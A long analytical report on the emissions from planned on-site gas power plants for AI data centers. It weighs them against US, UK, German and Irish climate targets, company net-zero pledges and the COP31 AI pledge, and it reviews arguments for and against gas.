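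The plants' extra emissions rise each year as the grid gets cleaner, because their own emissions stay the same. The full pipeline would add about 4.6 billion tonnes over 30 years if the grid average stayed at 280 kg per MWh, and about 7.5 billion if the average fell steadily to zero over that period. In the second case, nearly all of the plants' emissions in the last year would be extra.

McClintock, Mohan and colleagues (2026) scored these choices for Rhodium Group in *Assessing Data Center Power Options with the Transition Acceleration Framework*. The scores, with 10 the best, reflect how much an investment speeds up or slows the move away from fossil fuels compared with the world's current path. An ordinary grid connection scores 0. Seven years of on-site gas followed by the grid scores −3.3, and permanent off-grid gas scores −9.0. An off-grid site that gets 95% of its power from renewables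 and batteries, with gas as backup, scores 3.4, so being off-grid isn't the main reason on-site gas scores badly.

The −3.3 score assumes that the site relies on gas for only seven years, so it isn't evidence about whether lock-in will happen. McClintock and colleagues scaled the score by the share of a 20-year life for which the site relies on gas, which is 35% for seven years. If the "temporary" plant ran for all 20 years, the same method would give about −9.4, slightly worse than the score for permanent gas, for which they assumed an efficient combined-cycle plant.

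Global Energy Monitor estimated lifetime emissions for a wider group of plants, all the US gas projects in development at the start of 2026. It found that they would emit 12.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, e-mc2.gr reports, which is about two and a half times the country's energy-related carbon dioxide emissions in 2025. *Betting big on data centers* (Martos, 2026) puts the projects' total capacity at almost 252 GW, of which just over a third would power data centers on site. The rest includes ordinary utility plants, so the 12.1 billion tonnes is not an estimate of AI's impact.

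Global Energy Monitor's estimate comes to about 48 million tonnes of lifetime emissions per gigawatt, which a plant emitting at BloombergNEF's average rate would reach in 23 years. Applied to the 165 GW beside US data centers, it gives a lifetime total of about 7.9 billion tonnes. However, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double* (Martos, 2026) reports that engines and simple-cycle turbines make up nearly half of the proposals tied to data centers, but only 17% of other gas projects in development worldwide. On-site plants could therefore emit more per unit of electricity than Global Energy Monitor's average, and could also be cheaper to retire early.

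## What the emissions mean for national climate targets

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target for cutting greenhouse gases, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). Countries have to file a new one every five years, according to the UK government's *UK's 2035 Nationally Determined Contribution (NDC) emissions reduction target*, and the latest round covers 2031 to 2035. The agreement has no penalty for missing a target.

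Rich countries usually promise a percentage cut from the emissions of an earlier year, the base year. The promise converts easily into a yearly level of emissions:

allowed emissions = base-year emissions × (1 − promised cut)

### The US pledge for 2035

In December 2024, a month before Joe Biden left office, the United States promised to cut its net emissions to between 61% and 66% below the 2005 level by 2035. Enerdata's *The US unveils a new NDC targeting an emissions reduction of 61-66%* gives the 2005 level as 6,587 million tonnes of CO2e, so:

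6,587 million tonnes × (1 − 0.61) ≈ 2,569 million tonnes

6,587 million tonnes × (1 − 0.66) ≈ 2,240 million tonnes

These are net figures, which subtract the carbon dioxide that forests and other land absorb.

If developers built every announced US plant, the 345 million tonnes a year in BloombergNEF's estimate would be 13% to 15% of the emissions the pledge allows for the whole country. The table gives the same calculation for other cases. The 50 GW case is the rough central guess for 2035, and its added emissions are calculated from the ratio of added to total emissions in BloombergNEF's estimate.

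| Case | Million tonnes of CO2e a year | Share of the level pledged for 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| All 165 GW, total emissions | 345 | 13% to 15% |
| All 165 GW, added emissions | 152 | 6% to 7% |
| 50 GW, total emissions | 105 | 4% to 5% |
| 50 GW, added emissions | 46 | about 2% |
| Operating or under construction, total emissions | 43 | just under 2% |

The figure of 152 million tonnes is a poor measure of the plants' effect on the pledge, because it seems to compare them with a 2035 grid that emits about 280 kg per MWh. A country on course to meet the pledge would have a much cleaner grid, so the plants would add more to its emissions. Biden's goal was carbon-free electricity by 2035. If the grid emitted 100 kg per MWh, plants that emit 500 kg per MWh and generate 690 TWh a year would add about 276 million tonnes, or 11% to 12% of the pledged level. If the grid were carbon-free, they would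 add all 345 million tonnes that they emit.

The United States had already promised to cut its emissions to 50% to 52% below the 2005 level by 2030. To get from the middle of that range to the middle of the 2035 range, it would have to cut its annual emissions by about 165 million tonnes each year for five years. The added emissions from the full pipeline would cancel about 11 months of that progress, and those from 50 GW would cancel a little over three months.

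The United States was far from the 2035 level before the gas boom began. Its energy-related carbon dioxide emissions alone were nearly 5 billion tonnes in 2025, and its forests and other land absorb somewhat less than a billion tonnes a year. The University of Maryland Center for Global Sustainability modeled a "High Ambition" pathway in which US emissions fall 63% to 67% by 2035, so the pledge was close to the largest cut that optimistic modelers envisioned. On-site gas would make the target harder to reach, but it isn't the main reason the country is likely to miss it.

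If BloombergNEF left out upstream methane leaks, including them would raise its estimate from 345 million tonnes to about 460 million, and the share of the pledged level to 18–21%. Much of that increase might not appear in the national accounts, because official estimates of leakage are well below what aircraft surveys have found. A government can therefore meet its target on paper while the country emits more methane than the accounts show.

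### A target the government has dropped

The federal government no longer pursues the pledge. The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Three weeks earlier, President Donald Trump had announced that the country would also leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty underlying the Paris Agreement. Simon Stiell, the head of UN Climate Change, responded in its *Step back from climate cooperation will hurt U.S. economy* (2026) that the decision could only harm American jobs and living standards.

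The shares in the table are a useful yardstick because the pledge was the last official statement of what the United States considered its fair and feasible contribution. They don't measure a breach, since no federal agency is dividing 2,240 or 2,569 million tonnes among industries, and no developer will lose a permit because its plants would use up too much of that total.

The 2035 target may also matter again. The United States left the Paris Agreement under the first Trump administration, and Biden rejoined on 19 February 2021, less than a month after taking office. A president who rejoined in early 2029 would have about six years to meet the target. A gas plant that opened in 2027 would be only eight years old in 2035, and its owner might have a contract to run it for another seven years. Building the plants now makes any later return to the target more expensive.

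States, tribes and local governments can still work toward the 2035 target. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates countries' climate policies, notes that the Biden administration developed the target with them. It thinks they now need to strengthen their own climate action to slow the effect of the federal rollback. Their ability to limit emissions from on-site gas depends on whether their laws apply to it.

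### Federal and state rules for on-site plants

The strictest federal limit on carbon from gas plants was a 2024 EPA rule. It required new gas turbines that run more than about 40% of the time to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide starting in 2032. In June 2025, the EPA under Trump proposed to repeal all greenhouse gas limits on power plants.

Regardless of that repeal, the 2024 rule would have left out much of the on-site fleet. It applies to a turbine only if its generator can sell more than 25 MW to a utility's network, which a plant without a grid connection can't do. It also exempts turbines that burn less than 250 million Btu of fuel an hour, which is roughly 25 MW of output for a small simple-cycle machine. The rule doesn't cover reciprocating engines or fuel cells, which make up almost half of the planned capacity in Hausfather's estimate. The EPA wrote it for power stations that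 serve the public, when hardly anyone was proposing private ones of this size.

State clean-power laws have a similar gap. New Mexico's Energy Transition Act of 2019 requires the state's investor-owned utilities to get 80% of their electricity from renewables by 2040 and all of it from zero-carbon sources by 2045. In Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, the Clean Economy Act of 2020 sets a deadline of 2045 for Dominion Energy, the largest utility, and 2050 for Appalachian Power. Both laws set their renewable percentages for companies that sell electricity to the public, so the percentages generally don't cover a data center that makes its own power or buys it from a private plant next door.

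Project Jupiter, the 2.45 GW plant planned for Oracle and OpenAI's campus in New Mexico, would generate about 17 TWh a year and emit 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide or slightly more if its fuel cells ran at 80% of capacity. If the campus bought the same electricity from an investor-owned utility in 2040, state law would require nearly 14 TWh of it to come from renewables. By generating power on site instead, the developer avoids this requirement, and the utility has no reason to build the wind and solar farms needed to meet it.

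A state could close this gap by applying the percentages to any large electricity user, whoever owns the generators. It could also deny air permits or reject pipelines, as New Mexico's land office did with Project Jupiter's pipeline, but enforcing a climate target that way is slow and unpredictable. Texas, which has more than a third of the plants that Day and Chediak described, has no state emissions target.

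### Smaller pipelines, smaller countries

About 16 GW of the 181 GW in BloombergNEF's count is outside the United States. At the average rate for the US plants, that capacity would emit about 33 million tonnes a year. This is less than a tenth of the total for the US plants, but many countries' climate targets leave much less room for added emissions.

The next table compares the emissions from one gigawatt of on-site gas, 2.1 million tonnes a year, with four national targets. The European Union files one NDC for all its members, so the German and Irish figures come from national law. The allowed emission levels outside the United States are rounded estimates based on official base-year emissions.

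| Country and target | Allowed emissions (million tonnes a year) | Share taken by 1 GW of on-site gas |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 61% to 66% below 2005 by 2035 | 2,240 to 2,569 | less than 0.1% |
| Germany, 65% below 1990 by 2030 | about 440 | 0.5% |
| United Kingdom, 81% below 1990 by 2035 | about 155 | 1.4% |
| Ireland, 51% below 2018 by 2030 | about 34 | 6% |

A campus that would barely change total US emissions could raise Ireland's substantially. In the hypothetical case that all 16 GW were in Ireland, the plants would emit almost as much as the country's target allows.

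Unlike the US federal government, the EU and the UK require an emissions allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide released by a site whose equipment can burn fuel at a rate of more than 20 MW of heat. An efficient gas engine reaches that threshold at about 9 MW of electrical output, so almost any data center running on its own gas would exceed it. Governments limit the supply of allowances, so extra emissions from a data center should force cuts elsewhere. At an illustrative price of 70 euros a tonne, allowances would add 35 euros to the cost of each MWh from a plant emitting 500 kg per MWh.

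The threshold excludes units with a heat input below 3 MW each, which leaves a loophole for very small machines. The 450-kilowatt generators that Meta is installing by the hundred in El Paso would be well under that limit. A European site made up entirely of such generators might therefore avoid the system, however large its total output, though regulators would probably object if a large campus tried this.

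#### Britain's clean power target

The British government wants nearly all of Great Britain's electricity to come from clean sources by 2030. The National Energy System Operator, which plans and balances the grid, interpreted this as limiting gas burned without carbon capture to less than 5% of generation in a typical year.

Anthony at GridteamAI estimated how much of that allowance data centers might use. The trade body for Britain's gas networks said in April 2026 that seven data center applications had secured connections for a combined 15.4 TWh of gas, apparently a year's supply. At 40% to 50% efficiency, engines or turbines would generate 6 to 8 TWh of electricity from it. One of the system operator's two pathways for 2030 includes 18.1 TWh of gas power, so the seven sites could account for between a third and just over two-fifths of it.

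That is an upper estimate, because some of the seven may never be built and others may want gas only for backup. The operator's pathway may also exclude demand from data centers that never use the grid, in which case their gas would add to the 18.1 TWh instead of displacing other plants within it. Demand extends well beyond these seven, however. The regulator's data suggested about 117 active cases of data centers seeking a gas connection, from first enquiries to formal applications.

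Whether the gas counts toward the target depends on the equipment. The energy department's definition of generation includes power that businesses make for themselves, so a gas engine that only makes electricity for a data center counts. The definition leaves out most combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and use the waste heat. The government excluded these because electricity isn't their main purpose and because it already counts their emissions in industry's share of the national carbon budget. That made sense for a paper mill, but a data center that sent its engines' waste heat to nearby homes, or used it to run cooling equipment, might qualify for the same exclusion even though it would burn gas mainly to make electricity.

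The UK's NDC has no such exception, since it covers all greenhouse gases released in the country. Burning 15.4 TWh of gas produces about 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, just under 2% of what the UK's target allows in 2035. The NDC excludes leaks from foreign gas wells and pipelines, which belong in the exporting country's accounts. North Sea production in 2025 was 75% below its peak, so a growing share of the methane leakage caused by British data centers would happen abroad.

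#### Germany and Ireland

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 requires all but the smallest data centers to cover half of their electricity consumption with renewable power, rising to 100% from January 2027. The rule applies whoever generates the electricity, but operators can comply on paper, usually by buying certificates from wind or solar farms. An operator could run a gas engine in Frankfurt and buy certificates from an old Norwegian dam, which would not reduce the engine's emissions.

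Ireland has less room for error, because data centers already use more than a fifth of its electricity. In December 2025 its energy regulator set new conditions for connecting large data centers to the grid. Within about six years of connecting, developers must match at least 80% of their yearly demand with electricity from additional renewable projects in Ireland, so an existing wind farm doesn't count.

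The same decision requires each site to provide generators or batteries able to meet its full demand. Many developers will choose gas generators, so Irish policy encourages on-site gas plants while trying to limit the harm from running them. The owner of a data center that uses 0.7 TWh a year has to pay for 0.56 TWh of new renewable electricity, but because the match is measured over a year, the site can still burn gas on a windless evening. Ireland's approach would probably keep added emissions low if the gas plants run only when the grid is short of power. The 80% rule is a condition of a grid connection, so it would not by itself bind a developer who stayed off the grid.

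#### Europe's data centers as a whole

On-site gas is only part of the problem that data centers pose for European climate targets. *Europe's data centre plans could hike electricity use tenfold, erasing renewable gains* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) estimates that planned facilities in 32 countries could add 116 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, about as much as Belgium emits. Existing data centers in those countries emit about 17 million tonnes a year. The estimate covers all data center emissions, from both grid and on-site power, so it can't be added to BloombergNEF's figures.

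This estimate shares the main weakness of the US estimates because it assumes that developers will build roughly 800 planned facilities at full capacity. Schmidt and Joyner think it unlikely that all of them will go ahead. Their results imply that electricity use would rise tenfold but emissions only about eightfold, so each unit of electricity would produce about a fifth less emissions than it does for data centers today. European grids may well improve by more than that before the last of these sites opens.

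Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. Schmidt and Joyner's team at Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists, spent a year piecing together planning documents, company statements and satellite images. The team had already reported that Microsoft, Amazon and others persuaded the European Commission to keep the figures for individual data centers confidential.

### Data centers at the COP31 climate talks

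The UN's yearly climate conference, COP31, opened in Antalya, Turkey, two days before BloombergNEF published its count. The conference ended on 22 November without its main political agreement. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for insisting on such a reference.

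Countries also failed to agree on guidance about what an NDC should contain, and the item goes automatically to the next session. They could have used that guidance to ask governments to report their plans for data centers. A country can still file an NDC without mentioning them.

COP31's main initiative on AI, the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, was voluntary and outside the negotiations. Signatories promise to power AI infrastructure sustainably, for example by "increasing the share" that runs on zero- and low-emission energy. They also promise to support better reporting of AI's environmental impact and to help developing countries use AI for climate action. Governments can choose further commitments from an annex, including one to "progressively require" that AI run on zero- and low-emission energy.

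The main text of the pledge doesn't mention natural gas or on-site power plants, and it doesn't define "low-emission". It encourages signatories to integrate data centers into electricity grids, which is the opposite of what off-grid developers are doing. But according to the text, its objectives "create no new obligations", so a company could sign the pledge and keep building gas plants.

Turkey launched the pledge on 16 November with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. By that morning it had 80 endorsements and 271 individual commitments, according to *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026), a UN News report republished by allAfrica. *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026) reports 90 endorsements at the launch, only nine of them from countries. South Korea was the only large economy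 to endorse the pledge, and the Chinese company Alibaba was the only big technology firm. Amazon declined to comment, while Meta, Microsoft, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia did not respond. The United States stayed away from the talks for the second year running.

The pledge therefore had almost no support where it could have affected on-site gas most. More than 90% of the announced capacity is in a country that didn't attend, and the largest US cloud companies had not signed. The ITU is keeping the pledge open until COP32 at the end of 2027, so they can still sign.

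Enforcement is weak even for those who signed. ITU (2026) promises to track progress every year until 2030, "ensuring accountability and momentum". But the pledge only invites signatories to review their collective progress, so any one of them can easily do little. Evan Tachovsky, chief data and AI officer at the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, argued in *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) that the pledge sets the right direction but lacks the means to hold anyone to it. Tachovsky wanted governments to require data centers to use clean power and fully disclose their energy and water use.

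### Company pledges

With the federal target gone, the main climate commitments covering US data centers are those that technology companies set for themselves, mostly before the AI boom. Three of the four largest data center companies are keeping their goals and Meta is reconsidering its own, but emissions rose by more than 15% at each of the four in their latest reported year.

| Company | Latest yearly change in emissions | Main climate goal | Status in November 2026 |
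|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | up 16% | net zero by 2040 | unchanged |
| Google | up 18% | net zero by 2030 | unchanged |
| Microsoft | up 25% | carbon negative by 2030 | unchanged |
| Meta | up 45% | net zero in 2030 | under review |

The emissions figures come from Clancy (2026), *Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset*. Amazon's figures include its delivery business. Sustainability leaders at Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all said that the expansion of AI data centers is the main cause of the increases.

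Meta is the first of the four to say publicly that it may change its dates. In its 2026 sustainability report, published on 19 November, Meta reported 2025 emissions of 11.9 million tonnes of CO2e after subtracting the effect of its clean energy contracts. Without those contracts, the total would be 21.7 million. Two Meta executives wrote that AI had grown faster than the company expected when it set its goals, and that long waits for permits and grid connections had delayed clean energy. They gave no date for a decision on the 2030 goal.

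The goal still appears on Meta's sustainability website, which also lists a promise to keep supply-chain emissions at or below their 2021 level by the end of 2031 (Clancy gives the deadline as 2030). Those emissions are now more than double the 2021 level. Meta would have to cut them by over half within about five years while building data centers faster than ever, so the review looks more like an admission than caution.

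Most of Meta's increase came from construction and equipment, so on-site gas can't explain much of it yet, but it could explain more of the growth over the next few years. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review reports AI data center boom* (2026), Meta's report says the company will use other methods, including building its own on-site power, where the grid can't deliver in time. In March, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask about a 400 MW gas plant in Ohio and one of up to 1 GW in El Paso, Texas. At BloombergNEF's average rate, the two plants would emit about 2.9 million tonnes a year, a quarter of Meta's present net total.

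Spokespeople for Amazon and Microsoft told Day and Chediak in August that the companies' climate goals had not changed. The gas plants planned for the two companies in West Texas could emit about 21 million tonnes a year at BloombergNEF's average rate, nearly twice Meta's net total. Amazon is looking into solar power and batteries for its site, which would reduce how much gas it burns.

Amazon has also set a nearer target, to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. Carbon intensity is emissions per unit of electricity, so the company could meet this target and still emit more if it used more than about 2.9 times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2019. That is quite possible for a company building campuses of several gigawatts.

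On-site gas also interferes with how these companies have kept their reported emissions down. Meta has matched all of its electricity use with clean and renewable energy since 2020, even though its servers draw power from the same mix of plants as everyone else's. Accounting rules allow this for purchased electricity, known as Scope 2. If a company owns a gas plant, the plant's emissions count as direct, or Scope 1, and clean energy contracts elsewhere can't offset them. A company that wants to report lower emissions therefore has a reason to let someone else own the plant, as Microsoft is doing with Chevron. The emissions would then count as Scope 2 for the buyer, which may be able to offset them with clean energy contracts, although the same gas would be burned at the same site.

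## How experts and commentators reacted

Several news sites summarized the November finding, but few people outside BloombergNEF discussed the numbers publicly. The main exceptions came on 24 November, almost two weeks after publication, when the GridteamAI newsletter objected to the headline figure and *MIT Technology Review* ran its article on off-grid gas. According to Newsroom America, that article includes a warning about "fossil fuel lock-in" from Musfika Mishi, who works for BloombergNEF and so is hardly an outside commentator.

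Most of the argument over on-site gas took place before BloombergNEF's November estimate. Day and Chediak published their estimate of 318 million tonnes in August, and longer critiques followed in August and October. Those critics were responding to other counts and estimates, some of them larger than BloombergNEF's. Their reasoning mostly applies to the November figures too, but none of them was assessing the estimate of 345 million tonnes.

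### Complaints about the headline figure

Anthony at GridteamAI called 181 GW a fine number for a headline but "a poor one for a British reader". The figure is about four times Great Britain's peak demand, but more than 90% of it is in the United States, and BloombergNEF's press release doesn't mention the United Kingdom. The warning is fair, though it isn't much of a criticism of BloombergNEF, which gave the US share.

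On 11 November, the day the report came out, EconoTimes stressed that BloombergNEF's total is not a forecast. The International Energy Agency estimates that emissions from all the world's data centers could double to about 350 million tonnes by 2035 (Schonhardt, 2026, *This climate problem isn't on the UN agenda*). BloombergNEF's figure for planned on-site gas plants in the United States alone is nearly as high. Unless the agency's estimate is far too low, much of that planned capacity will not be running by 2035.

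Jenny Martos, who tracks gas plants for Global Energy Monitor, told Axios in August that it is "nearly impossible nowadays" to separate fanciful proposals from those with a real chance of being built.

Anthony expected a similar objection to the newsletter's own British figures, since a data center with a secured gas connection may never be built. The newsletter's answer is that the same is true of the 73 GW of data centers waiting for grid power, and the authorities are reforming that queue anyway. That is a good reply, and it also applies to the 181 GW, because governments often have to prepare for projects that may not happen, but it doesn't justify quoting the total as though every project will be built.

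### Connecting data centers to the grid faster

BloombergNEF concludes that connecting new data centers to the grid is "the more sustainable option in developed markets". The reasoning is that developers build gas plants because they can't get a grid connection soon enough, and grid power is cleaner where they are building them, so shorter waits should mean fewer gas plants and lower emissions.

Hausfather had reached the same conclusion on 26 October, after finding that most on-site generators emit far more than the grid. He said that if companies are going to build data centers, they should connect them to the grid.

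BloombergNEF compared the main ways of speeding up connections and graded them on simplicity, the burden on developers, speed and climate effect.

| Policy | How it works | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity requirements | A project must meet basic criteria before it joins the queue | Easy to introduce, but little sign of faster connections |
| Financial commitments | Applicants pay fees or deposits, or guarantee a minimum bill | Stronger evidence, mainly from shorter queues |
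| Competitive selection | Authorities rank applicants, for example by sustainability in Spain and readiness in Germany | Only starting to emerge |
| Cluster studies | Planners assess a batch of requests together | No proven benefit yet from the first batch in Texas |
| Bring your own generation | Developers add new power plants to the grid to offset their demand | Can speed up access, but the new plants may burn gas |
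| Flexible connections | The site accepts limits on its supply when the grid is short of capacity | Can allow faster connections |

The recommendation's weakness is that most of these policies are too new to judge. BloombergNEF acknowledges that it can't yet tell how long data centers wait under them or how they affect emissions, so the recommendation rests mostly on reasoning about what should happen.

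Even in Ohio, where a new tariff cut requests from over 30 GW to 13 GW, the shorter queue does not necessarily move faster. Some of the missing 17 GW was surely speculative. But the tariff also commits customers to 12 years of minimum bills, which a developer can avoid by building a private gas plant. If some of the applicants did that, the policy moved their emissions off the grid instead of preventing them.

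With rules that make developers bring their own generation, the problem is instead that the new plant can burn gas in many parts of the United States. A combined-cycle plant would emit roughly a third less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than a simple-cycle turbine beside the servers, but it may also run for decades.

Faster grid connections are only part of a climate policy. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Center Power Play* (January 2026) modeled the growth in demand and found that current policies increase reliance on fossil fuels. Ensuring that clean energy powers the data centers would take stronger policies. BloombergNEF agrees that countries have to clean up the grid while speeding up connections. It also limits its advice to developed markets, because quick connections can increase fossil-fuel generation in countries that depend heavily on coal.

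*A Better Path to Managing Data Center Load Growth*, from the environmental group Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), describes conditions a state could set for data centers. NRDC recommends faster connections for data centers that agree to shut down when demand on the grid peaks, and tariffs that make them pay their full cost to the grid. It also wants developers to fund new carbon-free power and match it to their use hour by hour. Hourly matching is much stricter than the usual yearly accounting, because a company can't count surplus solar power from noon against the electricity it uses at midnight.

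Each of these conditions makes a grid connection cleaner but less attractive. If they apply only to grid customers, they give a developer in a hurry another reason to stay off the grid. A state that wants both speed and clean power would have to impose similar conditions on private plants.

Hausfather accepts that off-grid gas is currently the only option for many developers, because the wait for a grid connection is too long or the grid doesn't have enough generation. He wants governments and utilities to build more transmission, storage and low-carbon power over the coming decade. In the meantime, he wants off-grid sites to obey existing air pollution rules and add solar panels and batteries.

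### Adding solar power and batteries on site

Energy Innovation has long argued that power companies are too quick to choose gas when demand rises. Its paper *Dodging the Firm Fixation for Data Centers and the Grid* builds on a 2024 proposal to meet new demand with a mix of clean energy, better transmission technology, efficiency and customers who can shift their use. "Firm" power is power that is available whenever a customer wants it. According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* cited an Energy Innovation study that found renewables and storage could meet rising demand reliably and at lower cost.

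Those findings are about rising demand in general. BloombergNEF's two objections, land and dispatchability, are strongest for a single off-grid campus, which can't combine wind and solar farms hundreds of miles apart as a large grid can. Farms that far apart rarely all stop producing at once.

Suppose a campus uses one gigawatt day and night. Solar panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their maximum output on average, so the campus would need about 4 GW of them. At roughly six acres per megawatt, that would take:

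4,000 MW × 6 acres per MW = 24,000 acres

That is three times the size of Amazon's site in West Texas, where the company plans 7.5 GW of gas power. A working system would need even more panels to make up for battery losses and short winter days.

Land can't be the whole explanation, however. Meredith Fowlie, an economist who writes for the Energy Institute at Haas in Berkeley, California, points out in *Buying Time, Burning Gas* (2026) that developers are choosing gas even in West Texas, where land is cheap and the sun is strong. She notes that solar with storage looks competitive on published cost estimates, and guesses that speed is the deciding factor. A developer who chooses solar has to wait for panels, inverters and batteries, and can't easily move the farm to the next site the way xAI has moved turbines.

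The objection about dispatchability carries much less weight if the gas plant stays. One gigawatt of panels beside a one-gigawatt campus would rarely produce more than the servers could use, so it wouldn't even need a battery. In a year it would generate:

1 GW × 8.76 × 0.25 ≈ 2.2 TWh

That is a quarter of the campus's electricity. Emissions would fall by slightly less than a quarter because the gas generators would spend more time at partial output, where they are less efficient. Batteries would let the site add more panels and save more gas.

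A developer that adds solar panels to a gas plant has to pay for both. With gas at $4 per million Btu, the panels would save about $80 million of fuel a year but cost more than $1 billion to build. A developer that expects a grid connection in five years won't recover that cost from fuel savings, although it might sell the solar power to the grid afterwards. Developers will probably need another reason to add solar, such as a permit that requires it or a climate goal they intend to meet.

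Chris Wright, the US energy secretary and a former head of the fracking company Liberty Energy, is more skeptical of batteries. According to Pedretti (2026) in *Energy Pod Log #5*, Wright argued in a September interview that all the batteries in the country couldn't store five minutes of grid production. Luca Pedretti, who reviews energy podcasts, objected that nobody builds batteries to run the whole grid. They are used to shift electricity by a few hours, for instance from a sunny afternoon to the evening.

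The claim also appears to be wrong. US power plants produce about 500 GW on average, so five minutes of their output is around 42 gigawatt-hours. At the end of 2024 the country had about 26 GW of large batteries, most of which could run for two to four hours, for a total of more than 50 gigawatt-hours. Companies have added many more since.

### The case for on-site gas

The gas industry and the US government made their case for gas before November, so they were not responding to BloombergNEF. The strongest version of their argument is that AI has so much economic and strategic value that a delay of several years would do serious harm, and that the grid can't connect the necessary data centers in that time. They also argue that gas generators can power the data centers within months, that they work at night and in calm weather, and that the technology companies pay for them.

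Chad Zamarin, who runs the pipeline company Williams, told CNBC that gas is the easiest large-scale option to turn up on demand and has the "fastest speed to market" (Williams, 2025). Williams earns money by building on-site plants for data centers, but there is evidence for his claim about speed. Fowlie notes that once xAI decided to supply its own power in Memphis, it reportedly had the first Colossus data center running in 122 days, far less than the usual wait for a grid connection.

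Developers buy so many small machines because data centers need reliable power. Jaclyn Presnal of Williams told S&P Global that data center customers require power between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, which allows for almost nine hours without power a year at the lower figure and about five minutes at the higher one. A single large combined-cycle plant can't meet either standard because it has to shut down for repairs.

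Many small generators can supply reliable power without the grid. Suppose a site needs 100 generators and installs 120, and each is out of service 5% of the time. If they fail independently, the site would be short of power for less than a minute a year. But a frozen or broken gas pipeline would stop all 120 together, so an off-grid site also needs a second fuel supply or some other backup.

Presnal's design uses small simple-cycle turbines, so providing the reliability that customers want raises emissions, at least until developers can get enough fuel cells or other efficient small machines.

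#### Who pays for the gas

Williams (2026) also advertises on-site power as a way for data centers to grow without "raising ratepayer costs". This is partly true, because a utility that builds lines and power plants for a new data center can pass some of the cost on to other customers, and a private plant avoids that.

On-site gas plants still depend on the gas market. The price rise that Matthias Fripp of Energy Innovation warned of would also affect households, about 60% of which heat or cook with gas, according to Newsroom America. In Heatmap News' *Electricity Isn't the Only Thing Getting More Expensive Because of AI* (12 November 2026), two energy experts called for a pledge to protect gas customers from costs caused by AI, like the one for electricity customers.

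Wright takes the opposite view of gas and prices. He told Fox Business that gas would be key to lowering the price of electricity, EcoPortal's *Chris Wright asegura que el gas natural será clave* (2026) reported on 3 November. He and Fripp could both be right if producers drill enough new wells and companies build enough pipelines to keep gas cheap. Zamarin thinks the country has plenty of gas but too little infrastructure to deliver it. Pipelines take years to build, so a rapid rise in demand could raise prices in the meantime.

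#### Whether gas reduces emissions

In February, Zamarin credited gas with "reducing emissions by 60%" since 2010 while demand for it grew by more than half, according to Williams' *Natural gas infrastructure is the fix for surging energy demand* (2026). US power sector emissions have fallen by only about a third since 2010, and total US emissions by less. Zamarin may have meant that gas accounts for about 60% of the power sector's reduction, which would be much more plausible because gas replaced a lot of coal.

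Gas's record of cutting emissions is a poor guide to on-site plants, because those cuts came from replacing coal plants that were already running. A gas plant for a new data center usually replaces either nothing or a grid connection that would have emitted less. Jonathan Banks, a climate adviser at the Clean Air Task Force, acknowledged in IBTimes UK's *A Close Look Behind the Boom in Gas-Fired Power Projects* that gas burns more cleanly than coal, but said that with this much gas, "you're talking about a lot of CO2".

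#### The race for AI

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues that electricity will shape military and economic strength as access to fuel once did. It wants the government to treat energy policy as part of the country's technology strategy. In August, *US pulls ahead of China in building natural gas* (Patteson, 2026) described gas as the fuel that technology companies have turned to in the race for AI because it is available day and night.

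The strategic case for gas is an argument for getting power quickly, whatever the source. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, makes "speed-to-power" a central aim for federal AI policy in Virginia. The term refers to the time it takes to get electricity to a new site. Faster grid connections, which BloombergNEF proposes, would serve the same aim. The case for gas is therefore strongest where the grid will not be able to supply a site for several years.

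Gas may also be too slow in some places. Jigar Shah, a clean energy executive, has pointed to shortages of both turbines and workers to maintain them, according to Canary Media. BloombergNEF projected in July that US data centers would still be 19 GW short of power in 2035 even if the grid took on 7 GW of new data center demand every year and many large companies installed their own gas turbines.

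### How much speed is worth to everyone else

Fowlie's 5 October article is the best reply to the case for gas because she accepts that speed is worth a great deal to the companies. She cites estimates from RaboResearch, part of the Dutch bank Rabobank, that on-site gas power costs $100 to $165 per MWh, compared with $90 to $95 for grid power. Williams reportedly charges Meta $140 to $160 per MWh at two plants in Ohio. Companies wouldn't pay this premium if they didn't value the time saved.

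Fowlie objects that the price reflects what speed is worth to the company, not to the public. If Meta got six months ahead of its rivals, it could win customers and profits that would otherwise have gone to them, while everyone else would only get the technology a little sooner. Economists have known since at least the 1970s that companies in such a race can spend far more on winning than society gains from it, and Fowlie writes that in this race they are also burning gas.

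It follows that an ordinary pollution charge may not work well. The usual advice is to charge a company for the damage it causes and let it decide whether its product is worth the cost. In 2023 the EPA estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190. For a plant emitting half a tonne per MWh, the charge would be $95 per MWh, so a one-gigawatt plant running all year would pay:

8.76 million MWh × $95 ≈ $830 million

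That would add more than half to the cost of on-site power. But if the data center earned $10 billion a year, as in the lower estimates of AI revenue, the company might well pay and keep burning gas. In most industries, its willingness to pay would suggest that the product was worth the damage, but Fowlie argues that it might not be when companies are racing for market share.

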